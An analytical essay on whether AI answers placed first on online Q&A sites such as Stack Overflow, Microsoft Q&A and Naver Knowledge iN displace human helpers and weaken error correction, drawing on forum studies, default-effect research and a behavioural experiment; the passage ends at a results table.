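# Does Putting AI Answers First Drive Out Human Help in Online Expert Communities?

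## How peer communities answer and correct, and where AI answers now appear

A peer community is a website where volunteers answer one another's questions, or correct one another's claims, in public. Much of the research concerns Stack Overflow, a site for programmers. Microsoft Q&A serves users of Microsoft products, Quora and South Korea's Naver Knowledge iN take questions on almost anything, and Community Notes lets users of the social network X attach corrections to other people's posts. In *LLMs Killed Q&A Stars*, Shin and Son (2026) say that volunteers' motives include sharing knowledge, building a reputation and promoting themselves; on Naver, for example, recognised experts can go on to sell lectures and consultations.

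Until a few years ago, a new question on such a site had no answer until a person replied. Some sites now post an AI-written reply within seconds, and search engines show AI summaries above their links to the sites. AI-first placement means showing an AI answer before or above the human ones without anyone requesting it. It might discourage people who would otherwise have answered or caught a mistake. Many people also now ask a chatbot instead of posting their question (private substitution). Either could reduce participation in a forum. Which one is responsible matters because a site can move or remove its own AI answer but can do very little about ChatGPT.

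### One question, from posting to reuse

In 2010, someone asked on Stack Overflow how to convert a byte count to readable text in Java, so that 1024 would become "1 Kb". *The most copied StackOverflow snippet of all time is flawed!* (Lundblad, 2019) is an answerer's account of what followed.

An existing answer looped through the units from largest to smallest until one fitted. Lundblad remarks that a correct first answer with a positive score is hard to overtake, which Stack Overflow users call the "Fastest Gun in the West Problem". The advantage of being first therefore long predates AI answers. But this answer had a few flaws, which prompted Lundblad to write a rival that replaced the loop with logarithms.

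Votes then sort the answers. Users vote questions and answers up or down, and a post's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes (Shanto, Asaduzzaman and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding Suggested Edits in Stack Overflow*). The asker can also mark one answer as accepted. Acceptance shows only that the asker, who did not know how to solve the problem, thought the answer worked.

Lundblad's answer received more than a thousand upvotes and hundreds of thousands of views, but it had two errors. An early version mixed up decimal and binary units, which was quickly fixed. The other error lasted longer. Given 999,999 bytes, the code chose kilobytes as the unit before rounding the number, so it printed "1000.0 kB" instead of "1.0 MB". When Lundblad described this in 2019, nine years after the question, all 22 answers in the thread had some version of the bug. The obvious fix then failed on certain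 very large numbers and had to be corrected too. This display error was small and probably hurt nobody, but it is a warning that upvotes measure how many people found an answer useful, not how many checked it.

People who notice a fault in an answer usually point it out in a comment. *RAG-Reflect* (Shanto, Asaduzzaman and Ngom, 2026) calls comments "micro-reviews" and gives an example. In January 2011 a user posted a Python answer that relied on a module called "compiler". In December 2018 a commenter pointed out that Python 3 had dropped that module and named the replacement. The answer's code did not change until September 2022, so for almost four years the right information was below the wrong code, in a comment section that Stack Overflow partly hides by default.

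Most comments never get even that far. *RAG-Reflect* cites earlier work in which about 5% of comments asking for an improvement led to an edit. *Towards Better Answers* (2024) gives a similar figure with a different denominator: 4.6% of answers receive an edit after any comment. The two can't both be the same statistic, and it would be unwise to lean on the exact number, but on either reading a comment that leads to a repair is the exception. (Many comments are thanks or requests for clarification, so not every unanswered comment is a neglected error.)

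Editing is the step that changes what later readers see. Authors can edit their own posts at any time. Users with at least 2,000 reputation points, which the site awards for contributions that others find useful, can edit anybody's. Everyone else can suggest an edit, which normally needs two approving votes from reviewers. In their study of suggested edits, Shanto and colleagues counted 3.89 million up to May 2023, excluding those that failed only because they conflicted with another edit. Reviewers accepted 3.28 million, or 84%. In a random sample of 690 rejected edits, about a quarter would have introduced something incorrect or harmful.

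*SOTorrent* (2018), a study of how Stack Overflow posts change over time, found that 78.2% of edits happen on the day of posting and that the post's own author makes 87.4% of them. These counts cover edits of every kind, including tidying up, but they are consistent with the pattern one would expect, in which someone answers, a reader objects or asks what a line means, and the author soon changes the post. In a sample of 50 posts where a comment and an edit came close together, the two were clearly related in 34. A lot of correction therefore comes from authors who are still around and care about their answers, and an AI reply may not have such an author.

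The last step is reuse, which involves far more people than all the others. Stack Overflow (2021) logged copying from its pages for two weeks in March and April 2021 and found that 86% of copies came from anonymous users. Baltes and Diehl (2018), in *Usage and Attribution of Stack Overflow Code Snippets in GitHub Projects*, estimated that at most a quarter of the Java snippets copied into public projects carried the credit that the site's licence requires. Without a link back, a programmer who later finds the code can't easily learn that somebody has since fixed it. An error that isn't caught in the first few days can therefore spread widely. Lundblad's snippet, the most copied in that study, turned up in thousands of places on GitHub (a site where programmers publish code) and even in the source code of Java itself.

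A thread produces both help and correction. Answers help mainly the asker, and then everyone who arrives later with the same problem. Correction comes from disputing an answer in a comment, editing it, and reviewing other people's edits. Voting and competing answers do some of both, since a better answer that rises to the top pushes a worse one down even if nobody fixes it.

Correction capacity is a community's ability to notice, dispute and repair wrong answers. It depends on how many able people look at a page and how willing they are to act when they see an error. Either can fail without the other. The rounding bug in the byte-count thread survived despite an enormous audience, while a reader pointed out the problem in the Python answer but nobody acted for years. We therefore can't tell from the number of answers whether a community can still correct itself. AI-first placement should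 be compared with how volunteers actually performed, including the errors they missed.

### Three places to put an AI answer

An AI answer can appear inside the thread as the first reply. The question is still public and people can still respond, but anyone who opens the page to help sees that it already has an answer. Because the AI's answer is also public, others can object to its mistakes.

An AI answer can also appear in search results, above the link to the thread, as Google's AI Overviews do. The thread itself is unchanged, but fewer people may visit it, and some of those lost visitors would have voted, commented or eventually become answerers. Helpers who go straight to the forum don't see the AI summary.

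The answer can also appear in a private chat that replaces the thread. Then there is no page for a helper to find or a later reader to reuse, and if the chatbot is wrong, only the person asking can notice.

The South Korean company Naver has offered AI answers in three forms. Its bot has posted answers inside Knowledge iN. Its search engine shows summaries called AI Briefing. The Asia Business Daily's *When You Search on Naver, AI Answers* reported in June 2025 that the summaries' exposure rate had tripled since launch and that Naver expected it to reach 20% by the end of that year. Naver also runs a conversational search service, AI Tab, and Lee's *10 Million People Have Used Naver's AI Tab* (2026) reported that it had passed 10 million users by July 2026. If activity on Knowledge iN fell over those years, any of these three services could have contributed, as could ChatGPT.

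### Microsoft's First Answer

The clearest case of an AI reply inside the thread is First Answer, on Microsoft Q&A. According to Microsoft's help page, an AI-generated response automatically appears as the first reply within seconds after someone posts a question. Community members, moderators and in some cases suppliers can still post replies below it.

The asker can then accept the response, which marks it as the solution, and Microsoft highlights accepted answers on this site in green. An asker who rejects the response is asked for a reason and can then delete it or regenerate it once. The feature doesn't support a conversation, so the model gets no further information from the asker before its second attempt. The asker can then accept or delete the new response. Moderators can recommend or remove AI responses, and they monitor askers' feedback.

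The feature also answers only posts in English and skips any post with an attachment. Microsoft warns that AI responses may be incomplete or irrelevant and says they "are not a replacement for human expertise." It says people can still reply underneath, but its help page gives no figures on whether they continue to do so.

Under this design, rejecting the AI's response can delete it. This spares later readers a bad answer, but it also removes the public record that the AI got the question wrong and why. The asker's explanation goes to Microsoft rather than to the thread. The asker also again has the most immediate control over the AI's answer. Askers can tell whether a fix worked on their own machine, but they often can't tell whether it is unsafe or out of date, so a moderator or a passing expert still has to catch that sort of error.

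First Answer also made AI answers the default, whereas users previously had to request them. With Q&A Assist, an earlier tool from May 2023, someone drafting a question could look for similar questions or choose an option labelled "Answer my question", according to Microsoft. Microsoft has stricter rules for human answerers. Its Microsoft Q&A policy on AI use requires anyone who posts AI-generated text to name the tool, check the output, say that they checked it, and include the sources. Those who don't may lose the post, and repeat offenders may lose their account. A person can't have checked a reply in this way if it arrives within seconds of the question.

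The feature was working on 30 March 2026, when Webb (2026), in *I ask a question > AI answers, not what I looking for*, complained of getting no replies from people since Microsoft brought in AI and asked how to get a human to respond. An AI reply appeared nine seconds later, and the page listed no other answer. This is only one thread, and a complaint about the site may not attract many volunteers in any case. Another thread from the same month, *How do I get my question to post to the community*, shows two further answers below what looks like the automatic one, including one from a volunteer moderator. Automatic answers do not always stay up. In a discussion on another forum, *Microsoft outreached is eye opening, cautiously tread lightly with Microsoft*, a self-described Q&A moderator told a user that the automatic answer to the user's post was gone, though either a moderator or the asker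 could have deleted it. As of June 2026, Microsoft's help index still listed "AI First Answers".

Its potential audience has also grown. Microsoft Answers, the consumer forum where millions of Windows users had asked for help since 2009, closed in 2025 to make way for Microsoft Q&A (Windows Latest, *Microsoft kills Microsoft Answers brand in favour of Microsoft Learn Q&A*, 2025). The merger alone could change the number of answers per question, so a simple before-and-after count on this site would be hard to interpret.

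Some helpers are unhappy, though not always about First Answer. Under a Microsoft (2026) post encouraging people to contribute answers, one commenter asked what the point was when Microsoft-affiliated users reply with ChatGPT output and take the credit even if it is wrong. Microsoft answered that replies must be accurate and transparent, and that calling out errors is the right thing to do. The complaint is about people pasting in chatbot text, but placing AI answers first might also lead more helpers to question the point of contributing.

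### Naver, Quora and other forums

Naver launched its bot, Naver-AI, as a beta service in August 2024 to post answers automatically on Knowledge iN, a site that has received more than 970 million questions since 2002. Shin and Son collected 5,000 of the bot's answers to help train a detector of AI-written text, then ran the detector over 1.46 million answers from the site and flagged 5.18% of them. The flagged answers include text that people generated with chatbots and posted under their own names, so the figure does not measure the bot's share alone. The quarterly proportion peaked at 26.9% in the third quarter of 2023, about a year before the bot launched. Shin and Son's data run to the third quarter of 2025, but it is unclear whether the bot still operates.

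Quora was experimenting with something similar in 2024. A TechCrunch report from May 2024, excerpted in Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading* (2024), describes an AI-written answer on some question pages, with a link to continue the conversation in Poe, Quora's chatbot service. The link takes readers from the public thread to a private chat, so this one feature could produce both of the effects that researchers need to separate. Quora was also surveying users about whether the AI answers were useful. It is unclear whether the feature still exists in that form.

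Smaller forums can do this too. Discourse, which makes forum software, documents a setting that lets an AI agent respond to the first post of a topic, with humans following up if needed. The same tool can instead "whisper" a suggested answer to a human responder, who reads it before replying. Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow, has its own variant called Answer Assistant.

### The comparison that would show crowding out

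Crowding out occurs when AI contributions cause people to contribute less than they otherwise would have. What they would have contributed is difficult to establish. Many questions went unanswered before there was any AI, so a thread with an AI answer and no human answer is not by itself evidence of crowding out.

A site could test whether putting AI answers first drives out human help by randomly choosing which new questions get an AI answer on top. It could then compare the two groups by counting the human answers, the comments that dispute something, the edits, and the wrong answers still uncorrected a month later. Both groups would contain the same kinds of questions, and chatbots elsewhere would affect them about equally, so a gap between them would come from the placement. The test would not cover questions that people asked a chatbot privately instead of posting on the forum.

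Comparing questions with and without AI answers can overstate the loss of human help if helpers move from one group to the other. Suppose, hypothetically, that 1,000 questions would get 1.3 human answers each if there were no AI on the site. Now half of them get an AI answer, and some helpers move to the other half, so the questions with AI get 1.1 human answers each and those without get 1.5. The questions with AI get over a quarter fewer human answers than the others, but the total is still 1,300, so the community has lost none. If helpers instead get fed up and leave the site, both groups get fewer human answers and the comparison understates the loss. Assigning AI answers to whole topics or whole forums, rather than single questions, would reduce both problems, provided helpers mostly stay within one topic.

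Corrections need to be counted separately, because a missing second answer may do the asker very little harm if the AI's answer is right. The useful comparison is between wrong first answers from an AI and equally wrong first answers from a person, measured by how many are disputed and how soon they are corrected.

Microsoft's exclusions offer a rough substitute for a random test, because posts in other languages and posts with attachments get no AI reply. People who attach a screenshot or a log file probably have different problems from people who don't, so comparing the two groups directly would mislead. A better method would be to compare how much each group changed between the months before First Answer arrived and the months after. Even that would stop working if askers who want a human reply learned to attach a file.

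## Three views: AI displaces helpers, AI frees them, or the forums were failing anyway

Researchers, site owners and volunteers disagree about what AI answers do to peer communities. Some think AI displaces human help. Others think it takes over routine questions and frees people for the hard ones. Many longtime users think Stack Overflow, the forum at the centre of the argument, was failing before ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

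Most of this debate is about people privately asking an AI instead of posting on a forum, so the arguments need some adapting before they apply to an AI answer that the site itself places first.

### AI displaces human help

Burtch, Lee and Chen, in *The Consequences of Generative AI for UGC and Online Community Engagement*, a working paper from 2023, gave an early and fairly complete statement of the displacement view ("UGC" is user-generated content). Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, added an argument about what the public loses. Put together, and with a step about checking that both papers leave mostly implicit, the argument goes like this:

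1. Askers stop at the first adequate answer, which now often comes from an AI.
2. Answerers lose audience and recognition, so they write less.
3. Fewer people inspect each answer, so more mistakes survive.
4. Fewer newcomers stay long enough to become experts.
5. Answers get worse, which sends more people to AI, and the loss feeds on itself.

Burtch and colleagues reason that people who post a question mostly want information, so they have little reason to post if a chatbot supplies it. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compare this to an older "paradox of re-use", in which Google fills its information boxes with text from Wikipedia, so readers no longer need to visit Wikipedia. In both cases the asker never reaches the site. Under AI-first placement, the asker has already posted a public question, and may then accept the AI's reply and not return to the thread. People who still post may be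 quite different from those who never reach the site. By 2026, they have quite possibly tried a chatbot already and disliked its answer, so another AI answer may not satisfy them either.

Answerers have more varied motives. Drawing on earlier research, Burtch and colleagues list status, recognition and career advancement, all of which depend on how many people see the answer. They add that experienced users may also stop contributing if they think the AI's answer is as good as theirs. This mechanism fits AI-first placement most directly, because it could lead volunteers to give up even if they hadn't lost any audience.

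The best evidence that audience matters comes from Wikipedia. In October 2005 the authorities in mainland China blocked the site, while people in Taiwan, Hong Kong and elsewhere could still read and edit the Chinese-language edition. Zhang and Zhu (2011), in *Group Size and Incentives to Contribute*, found that contributors outside the block cut their contributions by 42.8% on average. This contradicts a standard prediction in economics. If people contribute to a public good because they want it to exist, those who remain should do more when others drop out, because they can no longer leave the work to somebody else. Zhang and Zhu attribute the drop to a social benefit that people get from contributing, which grows with the size of the group.

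Contributions fell more among people who had a user page or talk page (a public profile and a place for messages) and among those whose collaborators were behind the block, according to *Dividing the Chinese Wikipedia*, a blog post about the study. One would expect this if people missed the company and recognition. In a web appendix, Zhang and Zhu looked at the same weeks of 2003 and 2004 to check whether contributions always change in late autumn. They also analysed new articles separately to check whether quarrels over controversial pages explained the result.

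I would not read 42.8% as a forecast for any forum, though.

The evidence comes from an abrupt national block, which removed fellow writers along with readers, so part of the fall may reflect having less new text to improve. This evidence also fits private substitution better than AI-first placement, because the block stopped people from coming at all, whereas visitors to a thread with an AI answer on top still arrive but read something else first. The study doesn't test whether volunteers mind being second on the page as much as losing the reader altogether.

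A forum with half as many questions would get about half as many answers even if every volunteer were as keen as before, so a drop in answers doesn't by itself show a loss of goodwill. To show that lost recognition discourages people, researchers would need to find fewer answers per question, or volunteers who stop while there are still questions they could answer.

The claim that fewer people inspect each answer starts from the drop in visits to Stack Overflow, which *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (Burtch, Lee and Chen, 2024) puts at about 12% in the months after ChatGPT's release. Fewer visits may not matter much, since the byte-count bug survived despite an enormous audience. It matters more whether people who could spot an error still point it out. *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in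 which 217 users rated their own participation before and after AI tools arrived. The average rating fell from 3.37 to 2.48 for commenting, from 3.78 to 3.18 for asking, and from 3.25 to 2.99 for answering. Commenting fell most, and comments are where readers usually point out mistakes. This is weak evidence, because people were recalling their own past behaviour and there was no comparison group, but it suggests that a count of answers could miss much of the damage.

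A column in Communications of the ACM about the Burtch research notes that people on a forum learn from other people's questions as well as their own. A private chat doesn't give newcomers that, or any chance to start answering. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, has a similar worry. Marshall Miller, one of its product directors, said that fewer visits mean fewer volunteers who grow into editors, according to Huxiu's *Stack Overflow快死了，新提问竟比内测时还少* (2026), a Chinese technology site's article about Stack Overflow's collapse.

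People who hold the displacement view disagree about who is leaving. Burtch and colleagues found that the losses were concentrated among newer users, while del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found similar falls at every level of experience. The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026) reports a later study that found high-reputation contributors withdrawing at an increasing rate. The shortage of experts has already begun if experts are leaving too, but will take years to appear if only beginners are.

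Burtch and colleagues describe a short feedback loop, in which AI makes it easy for people with little expertise to post answers they can't check. Quality falls, and readers who want reliable answers turn to chatbots. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe a longer loop that runs through training data. AI companies trained their models on public forums, but private chats add nothing to what is publicly available. This has not so far made chatbots worse, which might have brought people back to the forums. Models have improved enormously since the Communications of the ACM column suggested that the quality of their output was already peaking, even as new questions on Stack Overflow dried up, so forums now face a much stronger competitor.

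Burtch and colleagues expect the outcome to vary between communities. They found no decline in Reddit's programming communities and attribute this to stronger social ties, since a chatbot can replace a forum's information more easily than its company.

### AI frees people for the hard questions

The same researchers also described the opposing case, that AI might take over rote work and leave people the parts that need judgement. It also makes answering quicker. In one experiment that Burtch and colleagues cite, programmers with an AI assistant finished a task 55% faster, and a volunteer with such a tool might take on questions they would once have skipped for lack of time. On this view, nobody loses much when an AI answers the hundredth question about the same error message, because the volunteer who would have answered it can do something more useful.

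Stack Overflow, the company, has made a version of this argument. On 29 October 2026, its senior vice president of community published a statement that reports of its death were exaggerated. Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) quotes the statement as saying that 64% of respondents to the company's 2026 developer survey visit the site less often for simple questions. But developers also report asking more advanced questions and coming to the site to verify AI answers.

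The statement gives a percentage for the fall in simple questions but not for the rise in advanced ones. "More advanced questions" could mean that the number of hard questions rose, or just that the typical question is harder. A rise in number is hard to believe. Huxiu's figures, from Stack Overflow's public database, show 1.34 million new questions in 2022, or about 110,000 a month, and 1,304 in July 2026. Even if every question in July 2026 was hard, the number of hard questions could have risen only if fewer than about one in 85 questions were hard in 2022.

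The statement also defends the company as much as the forum, citing the data that Stack Overflow licenses to AI developers, a product for businesses, and a new exchange where AI agents share and verify solutions. The chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, told ITPro in *If it would go away tomorrow, I wouldn't even notice it* (2026) that "Stack is far from dead" and that many people know only the question-and-answer part of the business. He may well be right, but a company can do well from an archive even after most of the people who corrected it have left.

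There is better support for the claim that people still want human judgement. The share of developers using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026). Trust did not keep up. Huxiu reports that in the 2025 survey only 29% trusted the accuracy of AI output, and that about three-quarters said they would ask a person when they didn't trust an AI's answer. (That person could of course be a colleague at the next desk.)

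Pang and colleagues also interviewed 11 users of sites including Stack Overflow, Reddit and the Chinese site Zhihu, in August and November 2025. Eight said they turned to AI first for quick or factual questions. Several went to people for design judgement, or when an answer had to be right. One used ChatGPT for quick syntax questions but still read Stack Overflow threads for debates about bugs.

Reading a thread to check an AI's answer helps the reader, but it adds nothing to the thread unless the reader also votes, comments or edits. A forum could therefore be widely used to check AI answers even though hardly anyone checks the forum's own posts. One interviewee said they trusted communities because of human experience, but wouldn't claim to still trust them if that experience were no longer there.

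The interviews also suggest that readers and writers see AI differently. Six of the 11 interviewees mainly read, and all but one of them were mostly relaxed about AI. Those who write answers and comments were warier. Two experienced contributors feared that AI would "flatten" expertise, leaving good human work with less recognition, and a commenter thought AI replies might discourage further discussion. One of the readers said that an AI summary on top of a thread "feels parasitic" unless it cites specific answers. Another had muted topics full of AI spam rather than police them. There were too few interviewees to show how common such feelings are, but the interviews show how a volunteer could have more time for hard questions and less desire to answer them. Pang and colleagues conclude that decline is a design problem and that communities can survive it.

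Another problem with the argument is how volunteers are rewarded. Many people share the same easy questions, so a good answer to one can collect votes for years, as Lundblad's did, while a hard question about an unusual system may interest five people. If volunteers work partly for recognition, AI is taking the questions that brought them the most recognition. Those are also the questions beginners could practise on.

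The boundary between easy and hard questions also moves. In early 2023, Burtch and colleagues found little effect on topics such as Amazon's cloud services and business software in Java, where a useful answer often depends on details of the asker's system that ChatGPT didn't have. Assistants built into code editors can now read the project directly, and Huxiu points out that developers no longer have to leave the editor or explain the problem to a stranger. People will probably still ask each other some questions, but not necessarily the ones that are hard today.

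### The forums were failing anyway

Critics of Stack Overflow have blamed its decline on the site itself for years. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* dates the start to around 2014, and Huxiu connects this with stricter moderation, as the site began to close duplicate and off-topic questions more aggressively. The aim was to keep the archive useful. The cost fell on beginners, who are the people most likely to ask something that already has an answer. (The date is a little generous to the critics. March 2014 was the busiest single month, but the yearly total peaked in 2016.)

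Huxiu cites a 2022 study of 968 posts by new Stack Overflow users, 49% of which were closed, left unanswered or downvoted without a reason. Not all of this was hostility, since a question can go unanswered because nobody knows the answer, but it was a discouraging start for many people. In April 2018 the company acknowledged the problem in a post by Jay Hanlon titled "Stack Overflow isn't very welcoming. It's time for that to change." A former regular lists the post among the references to *I Forgot About the Website I Used to Live On*.

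Stack Exchange's relations with its most committed volunteers were bad too. *AI Didn't Start the Fire* (Wu, Ajmani and colleagues, 2025) uses 2,070 messages and 14 interviews to study the 2023 strike by the site's moderators and contributors. The immediate trigger was the company's policy on AI posts. In late May 2023 it told moderators to stop removing posts for being AI-written, then published a policy that differed from the version it had sent them privately. But the strikers' grievances went back years, to decisions the company had made without consulting them and to a 2019 dispute that had badly damaged trust. After the strike, some contributors moved to other sites.

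This matters especially for correction, because moderators and heavy contributors do much of the checking. AI can also drive helpers off in this way for reasons unrelated to audience or to askers stopping early. The volunteers objected because the company wouldn't let them clean up AI-generated content.

Other places to get help were also growing. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?* mentions video tutorials and, from around 2020, Discord and Telegram groups where asking questions was more relaxed. People who move to chat groups still help each other, so a fall in Stack Overflow posts can overstate the loss of human help. The move is still a loss to the public record, because strangers will have trouble finding the answers through a search engine, let alone correcting them.

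Another possible explanation is saturation. Stack Overflow has more than 24 million questions, and perhaps most of the easy ones already have good answers, in which case fewer new questions are a sign of success. This is plausible, but saturation would cause a gradual slowdown, and new software keeps producing new beginner questions. A full archive also needs upkeep because good answers go out of date, as the Python answer did when the module it relied on was discarded.

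The most careful argument for older causes is a statistical test in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026). Ibrahim and Zaki repeated the same analysis for 66 dates before ChatGPT launched, treating each as the launch date. A sound comparison should find no effect on those dates, but some of the comparisons between types of community produced "effects" as large as those other researchers attribute to ChatGPT, because the communities were already on different trends. An old trend can therefore easily look like an effect of AI. The test doesn't show that forums were failing, and the Reddit advice communities in the study seem to have held up.

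Older problems don't easily explain how fast posting fell on Stack Overflow after 2022. According to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, weekly posts had been falling by about 7,000 a year since 2016, then fell by about 20,000 in six months. At the earlier rate, that drop would have taken nearly three years. The paper says more than five, which doesn't follow from those two figures. Huxiu, which also criticizes the site's culture, concludes that hostility alone can't account for the collapse.

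The causes may have worked together. An unfriendly forum can keep its users as long as they have nowhere better to go, and ChatGPT gave them a place to ask questions without having them dismissed as stupid. If so, the decline can't be split cleanly between AI and hostility, because a friendlier forum would have lost fewer people to the same chatbot.

### Where the views make different predictions

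These views can all be partly right, but they imply different answers to several factual questions:

1. Do people stop at an answer that appears by default? The displacement argument needs them to. If most people look past it, an AI answer at the top of a thread does much less harm.

2. When a search engine shows an AI summary above a forum link, does the forum lose contributors or only visitors? Someone who would have read one answer and left is a small loss, unless answerers notice the shrinking audience, as the contributors to Chinese Wikipedia apparently did.

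3. Do people still reply, and object to mistakes, after an AI has replied in the thread? This is the direct test of AI-first placement. If AI displaces helpers, human replies should fall even on hard questions. If it frees them, replies should fall on easy questions and hold up or rise on hard ones. If the forum's older problems explain everything, the AI reply should make little difference.

4. Did participation fall faster after ChatGPT than it would have done anyway? A yes would count against the view that forums were simply failing, but it would implicate private chatbots and say nothing about placement.

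5. Who left, and are there really more hard questions, or only a higher proportion of them? Suppose a forum gets 80 easy questions and 20 hard ones a week, and AI takes away 60 of the easy ones and 5 of the hard ones. Hard questions go from 20% of the total to 43%, although there are fewer of them than before.

6. Do wrong answers last longer when there are fewer helpers? They might not, if the remaining volunteers concentrate on checking. AI may also make fewer mistakes than the people it replaces, in which case a forum could lose correctors and still end up with fewer errors.

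7. Do people come back if a site bans AI answers, has a person check them first, or shows them later? If they do, the site's own choices were doing some of the harm. If they don't, the more likely culprits are chatbots elsewhere and grievances that are older than ChatGPT.

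## Does an AI answer shown by default change what people do next?

The displacement argument starts with people who stop at the first adequate answer. This habit is closely related to the default effect, people's tendency to keep whatever they get without choosing it, which researchers have studied for decades. The usual example is organ donation. Donor sign-up rates are in the high nineties in countries where people have to opt out and far lower where they have to opt in, even though the two forms can differ by a single word.

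Like automatic enrolment in a pension plan, an AI answer at the top of a thread appears without the asker choosing it. But it is a weaker default, because nothing happens if the asker ignores it.

### Why people keep the default

Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, discuss three explanations, which they call ease, endorsement and endowment.

Accepting a default saves effort. People may just check that it is good enough instead of comparing all the options. On a forum, reading the top answer is easier than scrolling down, and much easier than waiting a day for a person to reply. Whoever sets a default can also make it harder to opt out of. Chile used to let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, but later required a notarised statement.

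Endorsement means that people take the default as a recommendation from whoever set it. The effect is weaker when they distrust the source. When Microsoft posts an AI reply on its own site, users may assume that Microsoft thinks the reply is good, which they wouldn't assume about chatbot text posted by a stranger. Users who resent the company may instead trust the reply less because Microsoft posted it.

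Endowment means that people treat the default as something they already have, so they compare the alternatives with it and feel giving it up as a loss. In one experiment, simply labelling a policy "the status quo" made it more attractive. If AI answers shown by default have the same effect, a later human answer may have to be clearly better than the AI's to get any attention.

Labelling the answer as AI-generated may not weaken these effects much. According to *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a recent review, nudges (small changes to how a choice is presented, including defaults) work about as well when people know about them. Their effect does depend on whether people already wanted the option. An asker who wants any fix that works will probably try the AI's, while one who came to the forum because a chatbot had already failed probably won't.

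### How big is the effect?

Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 sets of results, covering 73,675 people, that compared opt-out and opt-in versions of the same choice. On average, the default shifted choices by 0.68 standard deviations (Cohen's d, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83), or about two-thirds of the usual spread between individuals. For yes-or-no choices, the shift was about 27 percentage points.

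The default clearly had the intended effect in 46 of the 58 studies, no clear effect in ten, and the opposite effect in two. To find out why the results varied, two raters scored how strongly each study's design drew on ease (the effort saved by not opting out), endorsement (the default implies a recommendation) and endowment (the default feels like the status quo). Defaults had larger effects when they drew more on endorsement or endowment. Ease made no detectable difference, but few studies varied how hard it was to opt out, so this is weak evidence that effort doesn't matter.

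Researchers also dispute how far to trust averages like this one. Journals tend to publish studies that find an effect, which inflates the average of the published results. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for this bias and found that, if anything, studies with larger effects were missing. Adjusting for the missing studies raised the estimate to 0.80. However, they warn that one of their tests can mislead when results vary this much.

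Later research disputed whether nudges in general have any average effect. In 2022, Mertens and colleagues pooled 447 effects and got an average of d = 0.43. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same data and got 0.04. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, used a different correction and got roughly zero. Defaults belong to a category that Mertens and colleagues call "structure". For this category, the correction by Maier and colleagues cut the average from 0.58 to 0.12, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.43. They regard the evidence on structure nudges as undecided, but conclude that the evidence on nudges that only provide information favours no average effect.

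*What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026), a post on the research credibility blog Replication Index, has since defended the nudges. It notes that 91% of the published estimates are positive. The correction methods assume that the true effects form a symmetrical bell curve. If that curve is centered near zero, almost as many nudges must backfire as work, and the methods imply that those failures went unpublished. But perhaps most nudges do very little, a few do a lot, and hardly any backfire. The published results can't distinguish between these explanations. Under the two corrections, the nudges that do work still have average effects of 0.26 and 0.44. The overall averages may therefore hide some effective nudges, but a site owner doesn't know in advance whether a new design will be one of them.

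Broader reviews also find that effects shrink after correction. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) combined 269 meta-analyses, and the average effect fell from 0.17 to 0.06. But that average covers incentives and many other measures besides defaults. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* estimates the effect of defaults separately at 0.58, but from only 14 observations and with a confidence interval of 0.17 to 1.00.

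*Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* describes another well-known comparison, in which DellaVigna and Linos found that nudges raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points in studies published in academic journals but by only 1.4 points in trials run by government "nudge units" and similar teams. Their main analysis left out changes to defaults, so it doesn't show how much the effects of defaults shrink outside the laboratory.

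Defaults probably change behavior more than most nudges do, but the estimated effect of 0.68 may well be too high. The effect also depends heavily on the setting, so it would be a mistake to apply that number to a forum. Experiments with actual AI answers are more useful.

### An AI to click on, or an AI that people had to consult

In August 2025 the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a consultancy that applies behavioural science to policy, ran an online experiment with 3,793 adults in the UK and US. BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) gives the results. BIT randomly assigned people to one of four groups:

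- The control group had no AI.
- The "click" group could ask an assistant called Pip, which ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, but could also answer without it.
- The "shown" group had to consult Pip before answering.
- The "reflective" group also had to consult Pip, but BIT had instructed this version to ask helpful questions and not give answers.

BIT describes the shown group as getting AI advice by default, which is a little misleading. According to BIT's *AI & Human Behaviour* (2025), people in this group had to send at least one message, although a request for help was already typed in the box. They could not skip this step, whereas a forum reader can scroll past an AI answer.

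Four of the tasks used setups known to distort people's judgement. In the sunk-cost task, a club organiser has paid either $30 or $300 for a non-refundable hotel room when the library offers a better room for free. People are more likely to stick with the hotel when the room cost $300. In the outcome-bias task, a taxi driver takes the more reliable of two routes to the airport. Half the participants read that the passenger missed the flight anyway, which tempts them to switch to the less reliable route next time.

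In the anchoring task, participants first said whether the number of babies born in the US each day was above or below a random figure, either 100 or 50,000, and then estimated the number. The true number is about 9,900. In the decoy task, participants chose between magazine subscriptions, and half of them saw an extra option that was obviously bad value and made the expensive subscription look better.

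The table shows how far each trap moved people, calculated from BIT's regression results. Smaller numbers mean less bias.

| | Control | Click | Shown | Reflective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished the experiment | 94% | 83% | 70% | 65% |
| People analysed | 1,163 | 1,018 | 862 | 750 |
| Sunk costs: extra people keeping the hotel | 29 points | 23 points | 16 points | 24 points |
| Outcome bias: extra people switching to the worse route | 32 points | 26 points | 10 points | 25 points |
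| Anchoring: shift in the median guess | 23,600 | 9,600 | 800 | 19,600 |
| Decoy: fewer people choosing the cheap option | 10 points | 18 points | 30 points | 17 points |

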